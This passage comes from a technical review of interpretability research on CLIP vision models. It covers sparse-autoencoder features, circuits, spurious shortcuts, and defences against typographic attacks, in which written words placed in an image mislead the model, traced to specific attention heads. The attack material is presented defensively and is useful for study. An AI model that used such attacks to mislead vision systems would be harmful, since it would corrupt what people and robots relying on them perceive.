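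The class-token features that Dreyer and colleagues study have no activation map, so attribution is the natural way to find where in the image they come from. It takes a forward and a backward pass per feature, which is little compute for the few features that a diagnosis flags.

### Location does not settle meaning

Even a correct map of where a feature is active doesn't show which property of those patches the feature represents. *From Activation to Intervention* shows two features that are active in nearly the same regions of the same images, although one represents whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. To tell such features apart, the researchers raise or lower a feature's activation in the patch tokens and use a decoder to turn the altered tokens back into an image.

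To test how much this helps, a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, was asked which of two similar photographs would activate a feature more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows results for SigLIP 2, which, like CLIP, learned from image-text pairs.

| What the language model saw | Bird photographs (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images with high activation | 61.0% | 71.8% |
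| The same, plus decoded pictures | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| The same, plus images with low activation | 67.9% | 73.5% |
| All three | 69.2% | 73.9% |

The decoded pictures helped a little, but ordinary photographs in which the feature is weak helped more. These photographs need no decoder, and anyone inspecting a flagged feature can add them with very little effort.

The same paper ranks patch features by their effect on a class-token feature, which gives a list of simpler features behind the complex one. The ranking covers only the patches that account for 80% of the gradient's size, so it also shows where in the image these simpler features are. The experiments used DINOv3, a network trained without text, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for CLIP.

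### Features without a stable location

Some patch features have no meaningful location, because large vision transformers tend to use a few patch tokens, often in plain background areas, to store information about the whole image. These outlier tokens have unusually large norms. A feature that peaks in one of them describes the whole image rather than that patch. The floor patch in the "Despair" example may be such a token, although Han and colleagues did not check this.

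Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, propose a measure that detects features of this kind, the Contextual Dependency Score. For each feature, they compute it as follows:

1. Take the five images in which the feature is most active.
2. Enlarge each image slightly and cut out two crops, one shifted by a single patch to the right and down. Apart from a row and a column at the edge, the crops contain the same patches.
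3. Record the feature's activation in each shared patch, once for each crop, and scale both maps to add up to one.
4. Compute the earth mover's distance between the maps, which is the average distance that activation has to travel to turn one map into the other.
5. Divide by the diagonal of the shared area and average over the five images.

In symbols, with $M_1^{(m)}$ and $M_2^{(m)}$ for the two maps of image *m* and *D* for the diagonal,

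$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{5D} \sum_{m=1}^{5} \text{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)}, M_2^{(m)}\big)$$

In ViT-L/14 the crops share 15 by 15 patches, so *D* is about 21.2. If all of a feature's activation is in one patch and moves three patches across and four down, the distance is 5 and the score is 0.24. If it stays on the same part of the picture, the score is zero.

Ro and colleagues call low-scoring features local and high-scoring features global. They chose the threshold separately for each model, from the gap between the peaks in the score distribution. For ViT-L/14, the threshold is 0.20, or about four patches of average movement. Of that model's 32,768 features, 4,881 (15%) exceed it. The share is 29% for ViT-B/16 and 32% for a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images.

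The measure picks out features linked to outlier tokens. In ViT-L/14, the global group had an average activation of 171.6 in outlier tokens and 2.7 in the others, compared with 25.4 and 52.4 for the local group. But the measure tracks whether activation stays in place, not how much of the image a feature depends on. A feature that needs a whole dog to be visible would count as local if it were always active on the dog's head.

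Ro and colleagues then removed each group of features from the patch tokens and trained new linear models on the result. In ViT-L/14, removing the local features roughly halved the score for labelling every pixel with an object class (from 26.7 to 13.9), while removing the global ones barely changed it (26.4). This fits the idea that local features carry the spatial detail. The results for image classification are less clear. ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.8% to 78.3% without the local features and rose to 81.3% without the global ones, but in the version for larger images it rose when either group was removed. Each figure is the best of five training runs, so differences of half a point mean little.

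These results don't concern CLIP's own score, because the features come from the final patch tokens and CLIP computes its score without them. For diagnosis, the crop test is more useful than the local/global classification. Shifting the image by one patch shows whether an activation map reliably indicates location, and takes only one extra forward pass.

### Linking features across layers

Attribution to patches shows where in the image the evidence for a feature is, but not how the network computed the feature from it. One approach is to train SAEs at several depths and compare their features. For a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, Lim and colleagues found that the top features represented the bridge at layer 11, but only its triangular shape at layers 5 and 8. At layer 2, the features were hard to interpret.

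*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) connects such features into a circuit, a small network of features that accounts for a prediction. The researchers trained an SAE for each layer's residual stream in three networks, including CLIP ViT-B/16. They estimate the strength of the link from an earlier feature *u* to a later feature *d* as

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

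Here *m* is the score of the predicted class minus the average score of all classes, and *u′* is the median activation of the earlier feature. The formula extends activation times gradient, but includes only the part of the effect that passes through *d*. The method sums the links over all pairs of tokens, so the circuit does not record token locations.

To build the circuit, the method picks the *k* most important features in the last layer. It then picks the *k* features in the layer before with the strongest links to those, and repeats this step back to the first layer. It also corrects the gradients by blocking or rescaling the parts of the backward pass in attention and normalisation that are known to distort them.

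The main test of a circuit is faithfulness. The researchers set every feature outside the circuit to its median and measure how much of *m* remains, on a scale from 0% for an empty circuit to 100% for the full set of features. Another measure, which they call causality, is the average share of activation that later features in the circuit lose after the removal of earlier ones. These are the results for CLIP on 1,500 ImageNet images:

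| How the features were chosen | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.0% | 31.1% |
| By links to all later features, plain gradients | 50.7% | 40.3% |
| By links to features already in the circuit, plain gradients | 52.2% | 43.0% |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 82.3% | 53.8% |

Nearly all of the gain in faithfulness comes from the corrected gradients. This supports the earlier concern that plain activation times gradient is less reliable when the signal passes back through the transformer. CLIP also had the least faithful circuits of the three networks, while those of an ordinary supervised vision transformer reached 94.1% faithfulness.

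The 82.3% summarises eleven circuit sizes, from no features to all of them. The circuits people read, such as those in the paper's examples, have about three features per layer and may be much less faithful.

One of the CLIP examples is a picture of a mobile phone. Its circuit starts with a feature for uniform blue colour in layer 3, followed by features for a keypad in layer 6 and a device with buttons in layer 7. The last layers have features for devices that show the time and devices for communication. This progression is sensible and contains no shortcut.

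### A shortcut inside a feature with the right name

The paper's spurious cases come from the supervised network, not from CLIP. In ImageNet, freight cars often have graffiti on them. The last layer of the circuit for one such photograph contains a feature for freight cars, which looks appropriate. That feature draws on three features in the previous layer, for containers, wheels and graffiti.

This is the strongest argument for looking beyond the last layer. A diagnosis from the last layer alone would show that a freight-car feature raised the score for "freight car". If CLIP has features like this, the alignment rule and the outlier rule will both miss the shortcuts inside them, because the features have the right name and are normal for the class.

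One experiment covered seven classes with known shortcuts, including hummingbirds with bird feeders and koalas with eucalyptus. It measured how well the network could separate pictures of each class from pictures with only the shortcut, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing one spurious feature per class, found from a single image, raised the average score from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy stayed almost the same (84.9% before, 84.8% after). A method that analyses all the training images of each class reached 0.917.

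The shortcuts were therefore real, and the circuits led to features that mattered. But the researchers knew which shortcut to expect, chose images that contained it and picked out the feature by hand, so they did not test whether circuits can reveal unknown shortcuts. To show that, they would also need to report how often a reader finds something suspicious in the circuit of a class that has no shortcut.

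Tracing a CLIP feature back a single layer may not be enough. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse model to rebuild the output of each MLP in CLIP from features of the same layer and all earlier ones. Each layer mostly accounted for its own output in patch tokens, while many layers contributed in the class token. Even there, keeping the four most important of the twelve layers was enough to recover the original accuracy. This method covers only the MLPs, so it leaves out what attention adds directly.

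### Computation and reading

Locating a flagged feature in the image requires no new SAE, because attribution can start from the class-token feature the diagnosis already found. Tracing the feature back through a circuit, however, requires an SAE for every layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that each SAE took 12 to 14 hours to train on one graphics card, or about six days for eleven layers. Computing the links between features then takes a few seconds per image, but would take about 200 times as long without summing over tokens.

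Interpreting a circuit takes more effort than computing it. A circuit with three features in each of eleven layers has 33 features to interpret for one prediction. The researchers labelled 6,600 features by hand across the three networks and found those in the middle layers hardest to understand, since they often represent abstract things such as the space between two objects. The SAE at each layer also has its own reconstruction error. The researchers accepted SAEs that left up to 15% of the variance unexplained, and in some circuits the error term was an important part of the circuit.

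It makes sense to compute a patch attribution for every flagged feature, but to build circuits only for a few important classes. The best candidates are predictions that look sound at the last layer because one feature named after the class supplies most of the positive contribution. Even then, a circuit describes what attention and the MLPs do only indirectly, and tracing a cue such as written text to particular attention heads requires other methods.

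## What the method has found in general-purpose CLIP models

Most of the failures that Dreyer and colleagues found in general-purpose CLIP models come from the wording of the prompt. After running the outlier rule on a ViT-B/16 model and reviewing the flags by hand, they listed 76 cases of words with several meanings, 78 of compound nouns, 21 of text in the image and 57 of spurious correlations.

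A case consists of a class prompt, a flagged feature and the images from other classes in which that feature is strongly active. The case counts therefore don't show how often CLIP fails on ordinary images.

"Crane" is an example of a word with several meanings, and "Egyptian cat" is an example of a compound noun. CLIP turns the whole prompt into one vector, and its training doesn't guarantee that an image must match both words to score highly. A picture of another kind of cat, or of something else Egyptian, could therefore score well by matching only one word. In the cases involving text in the image, the written words or characters raise the score.

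*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of spurious correlations in ImageNet, such as bird feeders for the class "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car" and jets of water for "fireboat". Dreyer and colleagues included 50 shortcuts from that study in their tests.

### From a building site to an explanation

In the crane case, photographs of machines score highly for the bird class, and the flagged feature responds to construction machinery. The high scores could arise because the text encoder combines both meanings of "crane" in one vector, or because the image encoder confuses long-necked birds with long-armed machines. The flagged feature supports the first explanation because it is mostly absent from bird photographs, so the image encoder can tell the two apart.

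Dreyer and colleagues also tested linear classifiers, which use the same image embeddings without the word, and found that they handled ambiguous cases much better than the prompts did. The image embeddings therefore generally contain the information needed to distinguish the meanings.

### Features that match no expected label

Dreyer and colleagues searched ViT-L/14 for features that no label matched well. Besides the features for clip art, game graphics and watermarks mentioned earlier, they found features for US states, electronics brands and pairs of similar-looking objects. To judge what counts as a poor match, they used the alignment scores between ordinary ImageNet images and their class names as a baseline. A large fraction of the features scored below this baseline even with their best label.

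Some of these features are probably useful. For example, someone searching for drawings of dogs needs CLIP to distinguish clip art from photographs.

### Two measures of how well CLIP separates images

Dreyer and colleagues measure how severe the four kinds of failure are using AUROC, which here is the probability that a random image of the true class scores higher for the prompt than a random image from a comparison group. An AUROC below 0.5 means the comparison images usually score higher.

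They compute the AUC with two comparison groups. The "spurious AUC" compares images of the true class with the distractors, the misleading images from one case. The "valid AUC" compares images of the true class with images from all the other ImageNet classes.

An example shows why both AUCs are necessary. Suppose that every photograph of a machine scores higher for "crane" than every photograph of the bird, and that CLIP makes no other mistakes with this prompt. The spurious AUC is then 0, and the search results are useless to someone looking for the bird. But the machines are only one of 999 other classes, so if all classes are the same size, the valid AUC, which averages over all of them, is 998/999, or about 0.999.

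Both measures, like the outlier rule's flags, describe how images rank under a single prompt and don't show whether CLIP would misclassify an image.

### Short prompts, richer prompts and linear classifiers

Dreyer and colleagues compared three ways of scoring the images:

1. The short prompt is the part of the ImageNet label before the first comma.
2. The richer prompt uses the full label and averages the text embeddings of three templates: the name alone, "a …" and "an image of a …".
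3. The linear classifier learns each class from the image embeddings of the ImageNet test set, which has 50 images per class.

Prompts were less affected by spurious correlations than the linear classifiers were, but did much worse on ambiguous wording and text in the image. Larger CLIP models had higher values on both AUROC measures.

The result for ambiguous words is almost inevitable, because a linear classifier learns the class "crane" from photographs of birds, so the word's other meaning has no effect. The result for text is less obvious, since lettering also affects the image embeddings that the classifier uses. However, training should make a classifier rely on lettering only if the lettering is correlated with a class in the training images, as the logo was in the garbage-truck photographs. With a prompt, lettering can affect the prediction even without that correlation, because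 written words in an image can match the words of the prompt directly.

The two approaches learn from different data, so shortcuts affect them differently. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs, and part of one in another 15%. If the test set has similar proportions, about seven of its 50 hummingbird images show a whole feeder, and a classifier can lower its training error by giving feeders some weight. The prompt "hummingbird" depends on the captions CLIP was trained on. Those captions may also link hummingbirds with feeders, but CLIP's training data includes many other pictures of both.

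### What a longer prompt can fix

Dreyer and colleagues also tested the two parts of the richer prompt separately. The table shows the average change in spurious AUC compared with the short prompt, with standard errors.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Templates only | Full label only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 76 | +0.020 ± 0.032 | +0.135 ± 0.028 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
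| Compound nouns | 78 | −0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.060 ± 0.020 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Text in the image | 21 | +0.063 ± 0.033 | +0.068 ± 0.038 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

The full label helps most with ambiguous words because it often adds a word that fits only one of the meanings. For instance, the short prompt "mouse" matches both the animal and the device, but ImageNet's full label, "mouse, computer mouse", moves the text embedding towards the device. A template such as "an image of a mouse" doesn't distinguish between the two, and its measured effect is smaller than its standard error.

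The gain of 0.135 probably understates how much good wording can help. Many ImageNet labels have no text after a comma, so their "full" version is identical to the short one. For example, "crane" is the entire label for both the bird and the machine. Dreyer and colleagues also used full labels when they searched for failures, so their list is unlikely to include any ambiguity that the full label resolves completely. A description written to exclude the wrong meaning, such as "crane, a long-legged bird", should do better, but they did not test such descriptions.

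For text in the image, the evidence for either change alone is weak, since each effect is less than two standard errors from zero, but the two together have a clearer effect. Dreyer and colleagues call templates effective against text in their main results but describe the benefit as modest in the appendix, which fits the numbers better. They suggest that a longer prompt makes a short piece of text in the image matter less because the text matches a smaller part of the prompt.

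Longer prompts had no measurable effect on spurious correlations. The standard errors are small enough that an average gain above about 0.02 is unlikely, so the result isn't simply due to a lack of data. The short prompts probably left little to improve because they already name the right thing. "Koala" doesn't also mean a eucalyptus tree, so there is no wrong meaning to exclude. The full label adds "koala bear" and the animal's Latin name, but captions with those words describe photographs of the same animal in the same trees. If CLIP has learned to associate the tree with the animal, it will associate the tree with a synonym in much the same way.

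If a more specific prompt lowers the scores of the misleading images but not those of the true ones, the original wording probably caused the error. If their relative scores hardly change, the model is more likely to be relying on a shortcut.

### Where the fifty known shortcuts came from

Neuhaus and colleagues found their shortcuts without CLIP or a sparse autoencoder. They studied a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. In this network, the score $f_k$ for class *k* is a weighted sum of 2,048 neurons. For each class, they applied principal component analysis to the weighted neuron values of the class's own training images. The resulting components describe how images within the class differ, so a subgroup such as hummingbirds at a feeder can get a component of its own. The score splits into one contribution per component and a constant:

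$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + c_k$$

These contributions add up to the score, apart from the constant, because the network, unlike CLIP, doesn't divide by the length of a vector in its last step.

To find harmful components, they started from a grey image and changed its pixels to maximize one component's contribution. A component was suspicious if, for example, the resulting image showed a bird feeder without a bird and the network still confidently predicted "hummingbird". A person then examined ten components per class, each with its generated image, five training images and heatmaps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

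Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make a classifier predict a class when the object is absent. They confirmed that such features exist using real photographs from the 9-million-image OpenImages collection. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of feeders as hummingbirds, including two pictures of bees on a feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. They also built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features.

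Their tests included classifiers that started as CLIP models and were then trained on ImageNet labels. The measure resembles Dreyer and colleagues' spurious AUC but uses the predicted probability of the class. A CLIP ViT-L/14 averaged 0.912, compared with 0.917 for a smaller ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet. CLIP's much broader training therefore gave no special protection once a model had been trained on ImageNet labels.

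The ViT-B did better still, at 0.931, when tested as an ImageNet-21k classifier without the final training on ImageNet. ImageNet-21k has its own classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, so the model can label a picture of a feeder as a feeder. Someone using CLIP can imitate this without any training by adding "bird feeder" to the list of prompts. The spurious AUC of Dreyer and colleagues would not show any benefit, because it is calculated for one prompt at a time.

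Neuhaus and colleagues also propose a repair that sets the positive contributions of known spurious components to zero. It raised the robust ResNet-50's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. To apply the repair to other networks, they look for matching directions in those networks' representations. The CLIP ViT-L/14's score rose only from 0.912 to 0.914, and its accuracy did not change.

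### Did the sparse autoencoder find 57 shortcuts or seven?

Dreyer and colleagues never state whether their 57 spurious correlations include the 50 from Neuhaus and colleagues, and their paper contains evidence for both answers. They say their own procedure found more than 220 failure cases. The four kinds of failure add up to 232 cases, so this is correct only if the procedure found nearly all of the 57. Without the 50 known shortcuts, the total would be 182.

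But their examples of spurious correlations include the known shortcuts, numbered in the same series as the new ones but above 30,000. The SAE has only 30,000 features, so the known shortcuts seem to be extra entries added to a common list. If the figure of 57 counts the whole list, the SAE found only seven spurious correlations. A count that low would also fit the outlier rule, which tends to miss shortcuts that are common in photographs of the class.

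The seven-case reading seems somewhat more likely, but the evidence doesn't settle it. The difference matters a lot because wording accounts for 154 cases, which is 66% of 232 but 85% of 182. If the total is 182, the survey shows that the method can find ambiguous prompts, but it has found few shortcuts in general-purpose CLIP models.

Dreyer and colleagues could have tested the outlier rule better on known shortcuts, by running it on images of feeders, graffiti and eucalyptus and counting how many of the 50 it flagged. They could then have estimated how many real shortcuts the method misses, which they can't do from a list of its successes.

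### How the choice of images affects the comparison

The known shortcuts also make the comparison between prompts and linear classifiers less fair. The distractors come from Spurious ImageNet, for which Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers wrongly predicted the class. The linear classifiers of Dreyer and colleagues also learn from ImageNet labels, so they are likely to share some of these mistakes. Prompting CLIP doesn't use those labels, and the photographs weren't chosen for misleading it.

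The cases of ambiguous words, compound nouns and text have the opposite bias, against prompts, because Dreyer and colleagues found them by looking for images that prompts wrongly scored high. In both halves of the comparison, the images were chosen based on failures of the approach that did worse, or of similar models. A fairer test would search for failures of prompts and of linear classifiers separately, then test both approaches on the combined set.

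*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives some independent support for the conclusion about shortcuts. It ranks the images of each class by how strongly they show spurious cues. It then measures robustness as a model's accuracy on the images with the weakest cues, minus the accuracy one would expect given its performance on those with the strongest. Adding a linear classifier trained on ImageNet to CLIP's unchanged image encoder significantly reduced this robustness. So CLIP probably does rely less on ImageNet's shortcuts when it classifies with prompts, but the size of the advantage that Dreyer and colleagues report is unreliable.

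It also doesn't follow that prompts resist shortcuts in general. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) argues that test sets built around the mistakes of ImageNet models can miss the shortcuts in CLIP's own training data. Its own test set, CounterAnimal, contains photographs of animals against two backgrounds, chosen because a CLIP model did much worse on one than on the other. These backgrounds had little effect on models trained on ImageNet. Which kind of model appears more robust therefore depends heavily on which kind's mistakes were used to build the test set.

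### Whether larger models do better

Dreyer and colleagues report that larger CLIP models consistently separated true images from distractors better. But they found the test cases using ViT-B/16, which puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good models each give high scores to 1,000 misleading images, 600 of which they share. If a test set consisted of the first model's 1,000 mistakes, the first model would fail on all of them and the second on only 60%, so the second would wrongly appear to be much better.

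The distortion is smaller if models make similar mistakes. *Spuriosity Rankings* compared how much accuracy models lose in each class when the spurious cues are weak, and found that these losses had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of diverse models. This suggests shortcuts that mislead ViT-B/16 will often mislead a larger model too, though the figure doesn't cover ambiguous words.

The models also differ in training data. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 were both trained on DataComp-XL, but ViT-H/14 was trained on DFN-5B, so its better results may not be due to size. Comparing ViT-L/14 with the ViT-B/32 model trained on DataComp-XL avoids both problems, because the two share training data and neither was used to choose the cases. If the reported trend holds for this pair, size probably helps to some extent, although ViT-L/14 also cuts images into smaller patches.

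Wang and colleagues also found that larger models and better training data reduced the drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal. Two papers from 2025 question what these drops measure. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* compares CLIP's accuracy on the common and the less favourable backgrounds with and without OCCAM, a method that isolates the object before classifying it. The gap was about 10% for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6% for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, apparently the same two models that Dreyer and colleagues tested. Using OCCAM hardly changed these gaps, so reliance on the background can't be the whole explanation.

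*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by masking groups of related pixels and measuring how the model's output changes. It attributes the errors on CounterAnimal mainly to differences in viewpoint and object size, and to confusion between similar classes. An animal photographed in an unusual place may also be further away or turned partly away from the camera. A larger model could then close the gap by recognising small or oddly posed animals better, while still relying on the background as much as a smaller model does.

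Among classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, size made little difference to the known shortcuts. In tests by Neuhaus and colleagues, the very large EVA-G/14 scored 0.919 and the much smaller ViT-B scored 0.917, although EVA-G/14's ImageNet accuracy was nearly four points higher. To find out whether larger CLIP models have fewer shortcuts when used with prompts, researchers would have to search each model using its own SAE, instead of testing every model on ViT-B/16's mistakes.

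## Text written in images, from features to attention heads

A word written in a photograph can pull CLIP's prediction towards the word's meaning. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP then gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder reported that a single handwritten "iPod" note had the same effect on a picture of an apple. Part of the problem may be that the list of prompts normally has no entry for an apple with a label on it.

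Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. They studied a convolutional version of CLIP, but newer models have the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark on which the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by 26% on average. On the same benchmark, computer-generated text misled models in much the same way as handwriting. This is useful because researchers mostly use generated text to look for the cause.

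Written text accounts for only 21 of the failure cases that Dreyer and colleagues listed, but researchers have traced it further into the network than any other shortcut. One reason is that it is easy to add a word to an ordinary photograph and compare the two versions, which differ only in that word. Making such pairs for a background or a bird feeder is much harder.

### Setting text features to zero

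Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, looked for text features in an SAE trained on the last layer of a ViT-B/32 model. Their method has four steps:

1. Put a misleading word on every image of ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.
2. Select each feature whose average activation is higher on these images than on the originals by more than a threshold τ.
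3. Add every feature whose direction has a cosine similarity above λ with the direction of a selected feature.
4. Set all these features to zero and classify new images.

With τ = 1 and λ = 0.2, this gave 495 of the 49,152 features, or about 1%. The third step's threshold is loose, since a cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees. Random directions in 768 dimensions are almost never that close, so the added features are probably related to the selected ones. But some may respond to objects that often carry text, such as packaging, rather than to text itself.

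Joseph and colleagues tested the result on three benchmarks of objects shown with misleading words, many written on sticky notes. They compared it with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that learns an extra token to put before the class name in the prompt and leaves the image encoder unchanged.

| Benchmark | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Text features set to zero | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
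| PAINT | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Disentangling | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Removing the features raised accuracy on all three benchmarks and lowered it on ImageNet by 0.7 points. Joseph and colleagues claim to beat the previous best method on PAINT, but that benchmark has only 110 images, so the difference of 0.01 is about one image. Defense-Prefix did better on the other two benchmarks. The two methods can be combined because they change different encoders, and on Disentangling the combination clearly beat either one alone.

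The experiment shows that the 495 features together account for much of the effect of written words. It doesn't show which of them matter, because it selects features by activation rather than by contribution score. It also doesn't show how information about the lettering reached the last layer.

### Where lettering enters the class token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained two linear classifiers on the class token at every layer of five CLIP models, ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. One classifier predicted the object in the picture, and the other predicted the word written on it.

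The object classifier improved gradually across layers. The word classifier did poorly in the first half of the network, then improved abruptly in the second half and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in every model. Accuracy tended to rise after the attention part of a layer and fall after the MLP. This makes sense because the class token can get information from the patches only through attention. Hufe and colleagues therefore searched for the responsible attention heads.

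They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little, so that they knew which patches held it. If $A_t(x)$ is the attention that the class token pays to patch *t* of image *x* in a given head, the head's Typographic Attention Score is

$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

Each term is the share of the head's attention to patches that goes to the text. Most heads' scores did not stand out, but a few heads in the second half of ViT-B scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word classifier's accuracy began to climb steeply only after the layers with these heads.

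The method tests heads for removal in order of score, starting with the highest. It removes each head's contribution to the class token but leaves the patch tokens unchanged, and keeps the removal only if accuracy on images with misleading words improves. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one point or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement. The final sets of removed heads contained between 4.5% and 10.1% of all heads, for example 8 of the 144 in ViT-B.

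Another experiment changed how these heads distribute their attention. When an image contains no text, they tend to direct the class token's attention back to the class token itself, so little information from the patches gets through. Hufe and colleagues set this self-attention to a chosen value α and rescaled the rest:

$$A'_{\text{cls}} = \alpha, \qquad A'_t = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_t}{\sum_{t'} A_{t'}}$$

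Raising α made the attacks less effective and lowering it made them more effective. This is stronger evidence than the attention scores alone, because changing the suspected cause changed the effect in both directions.

### What removing the heads achieves

Accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points on ImageNet-100 images with added words, depending on the model, and by 9 to 31 points on photographs of real objects with misleading notes. On ordinary ImageNet-100 images, it changed by less than 0.7 points. The largest loss on any ordinary dataset was 1.7 points, when ViT-L classified types of aircraft.

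The method also worked on a version of CLIP adapted to skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, added text lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads brought it back to 81.4%. On HAM10k, a harder dataset with seven diagnoses, added text lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5%, and removing the heads recovered only 4.9 points.

Hufe and colleagues also tested a simpler defence than Dyslexify, using a text detector to find and blur the text in each image. Blurring beat Dyslexify on all five models (for ViT-G, 79.6% against 68.8%) and changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.3 points. They object that the detector has to run on every image and gives no insight into the model. Both points are fair, but someone who only wants correct predictions would probably choose the detector. The main reason to study attention heads is to help with diagnosis.

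### A separate sparse encoder for each head

A head can attend to a patch with text but pass on something else, such as the colour of the sticky note. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of Dyslexify in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* and try to measure what each head passes on.

They use a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict a later vector instead of rebuilding its input. Each of the *h* heads in a layer has its own encoder $W_i$, which takes only that head's output $x_i$. One shared decoder then predicts the combined output *o* of the layer's attention part:

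$$a = \sigma\big([W_1 x_1, \dots, W_h x_h] + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat o = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In each layer, 128 features stay active. Because the encoders are separate, every feature belongs to exactly one head. An ordinary SAE on the same outputs could combine several heads in one feature, making it unclear which head was responsible. Liu and colleagues trained transcoders for the last fifth of the layers.

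Liu and colleagues have two ways of recognising text heads. The simpler one uses clarity, the similarity between the images that activate a feature most. The top images of a lettering feature may be a book cover, a shop sign and a watermarked landscape, so its clarity is low. They average clarity over each head's features and select the heads that are more than one standard deviation below their layer's average. This requires no labels and no added text.

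A feature with low clarity may therefore still be a good text feature. Someone who examines only the clearest features is likely to miss the ones that matter most here.

Liu and colleagues found that clarity ranks attention heads poorly when the same few words appear across many images. They measured how much accuracy recovers when each head is suppressed alone, then checked how well clarity ranks the heads by this effect. On ordinary images, the rank correlation was 0.61 for ViT-B/16 and 0.28 for ViT-H/14. When they added words from a set of five to the images, the correlations fell to 0.17 and zero. CLIP places pictures with the same word close together, which makes text features seem clear. When they measured the similarity of the same top images with DINOv2, a model trained without text, the correlations on the images with five words were 0.59 and 0.28, respectively. The top images therefore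 still contained the information needed to rank the heads, but CLIP was the wrong model for measuring their similarity. Clarity scores from MobileCLIP-S2, which Dreyer and colleagues used for labelling, could have the same problem.

### The Text Attribution Score

The other way of finding text heads uses images with added text in a known position. For one feature, let $a_j$ be the class token's attention to token *j*, and let $g_j$ be how strongly the information from that token matches the feature's encoder direction. The head's total input to the feature is

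$$b = \sum_j a_j\,g_j$$

The attention weights come from raw scores $s_j$, which a softmax turns into positive numbers that add up to one. Raising one score therefore takes attention away from all the other tokens. The effect on the feature is

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - b)$$

The result is positive only if the token supports the feature more than the average token does, weighted by attention. The Text Attribution Score (TAS) sets negative values to zero and averages the rest over the patches with text. Liu and colleagues compute the same average for the patches without text and combine the two:

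$$\text{nTAS} = \frac{\text{TAS}_{\text{text}}}{\text{TAS}_{\text{text}} + \text{TAS}_{\text{other}}}$$

The invented example below shows how this differs from looking at attention. The head attends equally to the text and the object.

| Token | Attention $a_j$ | Match $g_j$ | Effect $a_j(g_j - b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.5 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Patch with text | 0.2 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Patch with the object | 0.2 | 2 | 0.16 |
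| Empty patch | 0.1 | 0 | −0.12 |

Here *b* is 1.2. The text patch scores 0.56, and the two other patches average 0.08, so the nTAS is 0.56/0.64, or 0.875. The text receives 40% of the attention to patches, so this head would look much less suspicious under Dyslexify's score.

A head's nTAS is the average over its features. Liu and colleagues select heads whose nTAS is more than a certain number of standard deviations above their layer's average, and they choose that number using a very small set of images with added text.

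The intervention on the selected heads is the same as Hufe and colleagues', with α set to 1. The class token then attends only to itself, so it receives no information from the patches through these heads.

### Results for five models and four benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested ViT-B/16, L/14, H/14, g/14 and bigG/14, all trained on the LAION-2B collection. Their fourth benchmark, ImageNet-100-Text-D, contains photographs to which an image-editing model added neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other lettering. These are the average accuracies over the five models:

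| Images | No intervention | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify | Heads chosen by clarity | Heads chosen by nTAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet-100 | 81.5% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| RTA-100 | 55.1% | 63.6% | 66.1% | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| Disentangling | 45.6% | 67.8% | 63.7% | 82.4% | 75.8% |
| PAINT | 55.1% | 67.8% | 70.9% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
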